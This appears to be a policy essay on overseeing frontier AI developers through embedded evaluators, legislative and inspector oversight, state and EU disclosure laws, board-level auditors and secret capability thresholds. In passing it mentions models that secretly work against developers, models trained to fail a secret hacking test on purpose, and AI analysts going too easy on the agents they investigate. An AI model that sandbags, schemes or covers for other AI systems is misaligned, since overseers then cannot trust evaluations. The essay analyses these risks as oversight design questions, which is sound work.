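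These terms are hard to reconcile with METR's assessment of 5 November, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The assessment may have come under a separate agreement, in which case later reports should contain fewer redactions. If they don't, the categories Anthropic announced are broader in practice than they sound. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already said that the company could not publish commercially sensitive information about computing and training, which is much of what someone would need to judge how fast its research is progressing.

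OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
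| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators can see unreleased models and training data, which outsiders normally can't. But thezvi argues that they still have far less access than an employee, because the projects are short and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat or talk to whomever they like. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

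Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

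The evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories might gain from a rule that excluded large consulting firms, but a firm that hopes to keep a valuable partner does have a reason to assess it leniently.

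Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators may learn less from employees than the new agreements would allow.

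## Can overseers with secret access stand in for the public?

Citizens can appoint a few people to inspect secrets on their behalf. Democracies already oversee spying and military plans this way, through legislative committees, judges and inspectors with access to secret information. These overseers have legal powers, unlike the evaluators that AI companies invite in. But much of their own work is secret, so citizens have to trust them too.

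### Secrecy now, disclosure later

The political scientist Michael Colaresi defends this arrangement in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). A government has to hide some plans from its enemies, but citizens may refuse to support plans they can't see. His solution is retrospective oversight, in which institutions later reveal what officials kept secret. Officials who expect exposure have a reason not to abuse secrecy, which gives citizens a reason to tolerate it.

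Delayed disclosure deters officials only if exposure would still hurt them when it comes. Suppose an official would gain 10 by hiding a failed safety test and lose 30 if the public found out within a year. Hiding the test would leave the official worse off on average if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the records open after 25 years, when the official has retired and would lose only 2, even certain exposure would not deter them.

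Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, tested part of the argument with data on press freedom, legislatures' oversight powers, and freedom of information laws that cover national security. He used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each state a strength and calculates its chance of winning a dispute as its strength divided by the sum of both sides' strengths. In a hypothetical dispute between two states with a strength of 1, raising one state's strength to 1.5 through oversight would increase its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win international disputes than democracies without it, and that they inflicted more casualties on the enemy.

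His book adds that such democracies spend more on their armed forces and have more public support for military action, according to the research note *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018). The theory requires that democracies with retrospective oversight can keep more secrets than other democracies, but the note points out that nobody had shown this. It examines the question using data on how often democracies mobilized their forces privately.

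Countries with strong oversight may also have better-run governments and armies, so oversight may not be why they win disputes. Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, points out in a review of Colaresi's book that such committees rarely look at foreign policy and mostly examine how the state watches its own citizens. If so, many of the overseers Colaresi counts were not checking the foreign policy decisions whose success he measures.

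Delayed disclosure might suit AI better than it suits older kinds of secrets, because AI models go out of date quickly. Officials could publish their verdict on a model a year after reviewing it. By then, rivals would learn little from the verdict, but the officials responsible might still be in office. They would have to keep the test tasks secret for as long as they used them.

### Overseers who depend on the people they oversee

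In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that overseers can stand in for the public. To decide whether officials are misusing secrecy, an overseer needs to see what they are hiding, but the officials usually control who sees it.

The Claremont Review of Books recounts one of Sagar's examples of judges deferring to an agency. In a 1980 case, the activist Morton Halperin asked the CIA for the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired. The agency replied that a foreign analyst could work out the size and nature of a covert operation from a large legal bill. The judge, Malcolm Wilkey, ruled for the CIA because a court without expertise had to give the agency's statements "substantial weight". Officials could similarly argue that disclosing the length of an AI review would reveal how much a model worried them, and a judge would find it hard to contradict them.

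Congress depends on the executive for its information. Sagar considers letting a small group of legislators know everything, but thinks the public would then suspect them too, because it couldn't see how they worked. In a review for a CIA journal, also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz adds that legislators normally can't disclose or publicly investigate the intelligence activities they are briefed on. Congress is a more effective overseer after a leak reveals what it should investigate.

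Congress is responsible for some of the weakness. Zegart, a political scientist, blames its limited expertise and its weak control over intelligence budgets, and traces both partly to what helps members win elections. Other countries have similar problems. *Overseen or Overlooked?*, a book based on more than a dozen cases around the world, found that legislatures lack both the capacity and the motivation to oversee armed forces, according to a review by Vance (2026). The book's three researchers had expected presidential and parliamentary systems to differ, but they write in The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) that oversight varied widely within each system. It depended on how many oversight bodies there were, what they focused on and how far the executive controlled them.

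Sagar may be too pessimistic about overseers inside the executive. Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks* cites a panel of officials that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012, the panel completely overturned agencies' decisions in 27 percent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 percent. People probably appealed the weakest decisions, so these rates can't be generalized to all secrets, but they show that officials with access will sometimes rule against their colleagues. Congress can also force disclosure. A 1992 law led to the release of millions of pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, often over the agencies' objections.

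### When a leak is justified

Sagar concludes that unauthorized leaks expose wrongdoing more reliably than official overseers do. He calls relying on leaks "bitter medicine" because it lets unelected officials and journalists decide which secrets to reveal. The public also can't be sure which leaks are true or whose interests they serve.

He therefore sets five conditions. A leak should reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, disclose no more than necessary, and come from someone who gives their name. He relaxes the last condition for gross wrongdoing because officials who have to identify themselves may stay silent. In the Claremont Review of Books, Gabriel Schoenfeld reads the limit on disclosure as also requiring leakers to try every official channel first.

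These conditions don't settle hard cases. Aftergood thinks Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, appears to have met most or all of them. Schoenfeld thinks he met only one, by giving his name. They disagree mainly about how much damage Snowden did, which outsiders can't measure without seeing more secrets.

For AI, Sagar's conditions would clearly rule out leaking a model or the tasks in a classified benchmark. They might allow an official to leak a memo showing that colleagues had hidden a dangerous test result. They apply less clearly to a company employee who leaks a similar memo, because a private company doesn't hold public authority. To cover that case, Sagar's theory would have to include private conduct that endangers the public.

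### The double black box

An overseer with access to every classified file may still not understand why an AI system made a decision. Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about this problem. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain in a podcast named after the book that the outer box is official secrecy and the inner box is the AI itself.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, describes how government secrecy and the opacity of AI each make the other harder to penetrate. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know how much a weapon did by itself, or whether analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

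Overseers can sometimes judge a system without understanding it, though, by checking a random sample of its decisions, as long as they can establish whether those decisions were right. Suppose a system wrongly identifies 10 percent of its targets. Investigators who examined 100 targets at random would usually find between 4 and 16 mistakes, which would be enough to contradict an agency that claimed an error rate of 1 percent. However, sampling will probably miss rare disasters. If the system made one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 100 would have only a 1 percent chance of including it.

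Deeks wants Congress to pass a statute limiting the government's use of high-risk AI in national security. It would ban AI from nuclear command and control, set up a joint committee on AI, and require agencies to report to Congress much as they do for covert action. She also proposes an expert board with access to classified information, and asks the executive branch for "radical transparency" about how it plans to use AI.

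Patel supports most of this but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert action is a distinct event that officials can report, while an AI system on a battlefield may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted to hear about, and its members might not understand what they were told. General statements about how the military intends to use AI could also be boilerplate.

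She suggests copying a rule for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve surveillance. Congress required the government to consider declassifying the court's most significant opinions, and the redacted versions showed the public how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. Officials could also consider declassifying the yearly inventories of high-impact AI that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to compile. The agencies' duties may have changed since, because President Trump signed a new directive on AI in national security in 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026).

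### What overseers of AI receive now

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new models, including Mythos Preview, to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to A News, which cites Axios. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement", and nothing in the report suggests that they were mandatory. The staff could ask questions, but they had no test results of their own to compare with the answers. A bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would instead require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it received a report of a serious incident.

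Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, can demand an agency's records on their own initiative. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can also take urgent complaints to them. If an inspector general finds a complaint credible, the head of the agency is supposed to send it to Congress within seven days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general told Congress that a complaint existed, so Congress knew something was being withheld, though not what it said. But a president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

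California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The office can therefore learn about the risks of undisclosed models, which Executive Order 14409 may not cover.

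California's act lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The public can't request the summaries or incident reports that go to the state, because the act exempts them from the public records law. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or within the company, but not if they go to a newspaper.

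New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act work similarly. Under a code of practice that many leading developers have signed, the EU's AI Office receives a detailed risk report on each of the most capable models, while the public gets at most a summary.

| Channel | What overseers receive | Who receives it | What the public may not see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
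| Company briefings | Whatever the company presents | Congressional staff or members | All of it, if classified | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Risk summaries for internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The summaries and individual incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Trade secrets and details that could endanger the public | Takes effect in January 2027 |
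| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Risk reports and serious incidents | AI Office | Full risk reports and commercially sensitive details | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The three laws give officials more information than they give the public, but the officials still rely on what developers tell them. If a developer never ran a test, its summary will contain no result for it. But the AI Office also has the power to demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

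### Auditors who report to the board

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, puts most of the oversight inside the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

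At the 3 December meeting, CNA reports, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

A listed company's financial auditor is also paid by the company it examines. But financial auditors apply common accounting standards, and investors can read their opinion in the annual report. Under the accord, the companies are to develop standards together, and the audit reports go to the board committee. Directors could use the reports to stop a dangerous project, but they also have a duty to the company, and a finding that would alarm the public might lower its share price. Legislators and citizens would gain more from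 the audits if companies had to publish at least the auditor's overall opinion.

### Help from a supplier

Legislatures and inspectors that lack expertise could get some of it from the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. OpenAI also plans to work with them over the next year on tools for examining the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what information the system received, what it produced and which other software it used. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings, and only authorized officials could see them.

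This would help short-staffed overseers, since a committee with three technical staff can't read millions of lines of logs. But OpenAI sells AI to the US military, so some overseers would be using its tools to examine decisions made with its own models. An overseer that depends on free credits may hesitate to criticize the company providing them, or may become a paying customer when they run out. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would help a committee that wanted to check the results with a competitor's model. There is good reason to do so, because METR found AI analysts too charitable to the agents they were investigating.

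Deeks warns that technology companies can make the double black box worse, for example by misrepresenting how well their systems work. A legislature could avoid the conflict of interest by paying for its own experts. Even if OpenAI's tools work perfectly, the public won't see the findings, so it will benefit only if the overseers act on them.

### A public threshold with a secret test

Officials could also reduce how much citizens have to take on trust by publishing the rules of a review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption strength or computer hardware performance at which its rules applied, so companies could look up whether a product was covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

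For frontier models, De Mooy proposes a public threshold based on computing power or on abilities such as automated hacking, with a classified benchmark behind it. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. She also wants published criteria for choosing the organizations that get early access, which numbered roughly 100 in August. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it. A developer that objected to a decision would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The lawsuit over the framework seeks similar information.

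Officials may object that companies will design products to fall just below a published threshold. This has happened with export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high performance with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip much like its restricted A100 but with connections a third slower, so the rule didn't cover it. The government changed the rule a year later. Publishing the threshold made it easy to evade, but it also let anyone see how Nvidia evaded it.

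A threshold based only on computing power would be even easier to avoid. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that first needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have an equally dangerous equivalent needing only 10²⁶ a year later and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training with relatively little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important later changes. Officials would also need the authority to update the criteria.

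A threshold based on ability is harder to game if the tasks stay secret. Suppose a model must be reviewed if it completes at least 50 of 100 secret hacking tasks. The developer can only estimate its model's score from practice tasks. If that estimate could be off by up to 10 points, the developer has to keep the practice score below 40 to be sure of avoiding review. An honest developer would do this by making its model worse at hacking, which is no loss to the government. A dishonest one could train the model to fail the test on purpose, but it could also do that if the threshold were secret.

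Secrecy may not hide the threshold from the companies best placed to game it. Developers in the programme can ask officials whether a model is covered, but Congress, customers and other developers can't. A developer with several versions of a model could ask about a middling one, then about a stronger or weaker one depending on the answer. If it could estimate each version's score, five answers would narrow a threshold somewhere between 0 and 100 to a range of about three points, though officials might notice and stop answering.

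De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it reviewed only a few models, readers could probably match each decision to a company, and a developer whose model had problems might stop volunteering for review. Officials could reduce that risk by delaying publication. If they left disclosure to the companies, the public would hear mostly about the reviews that went well.
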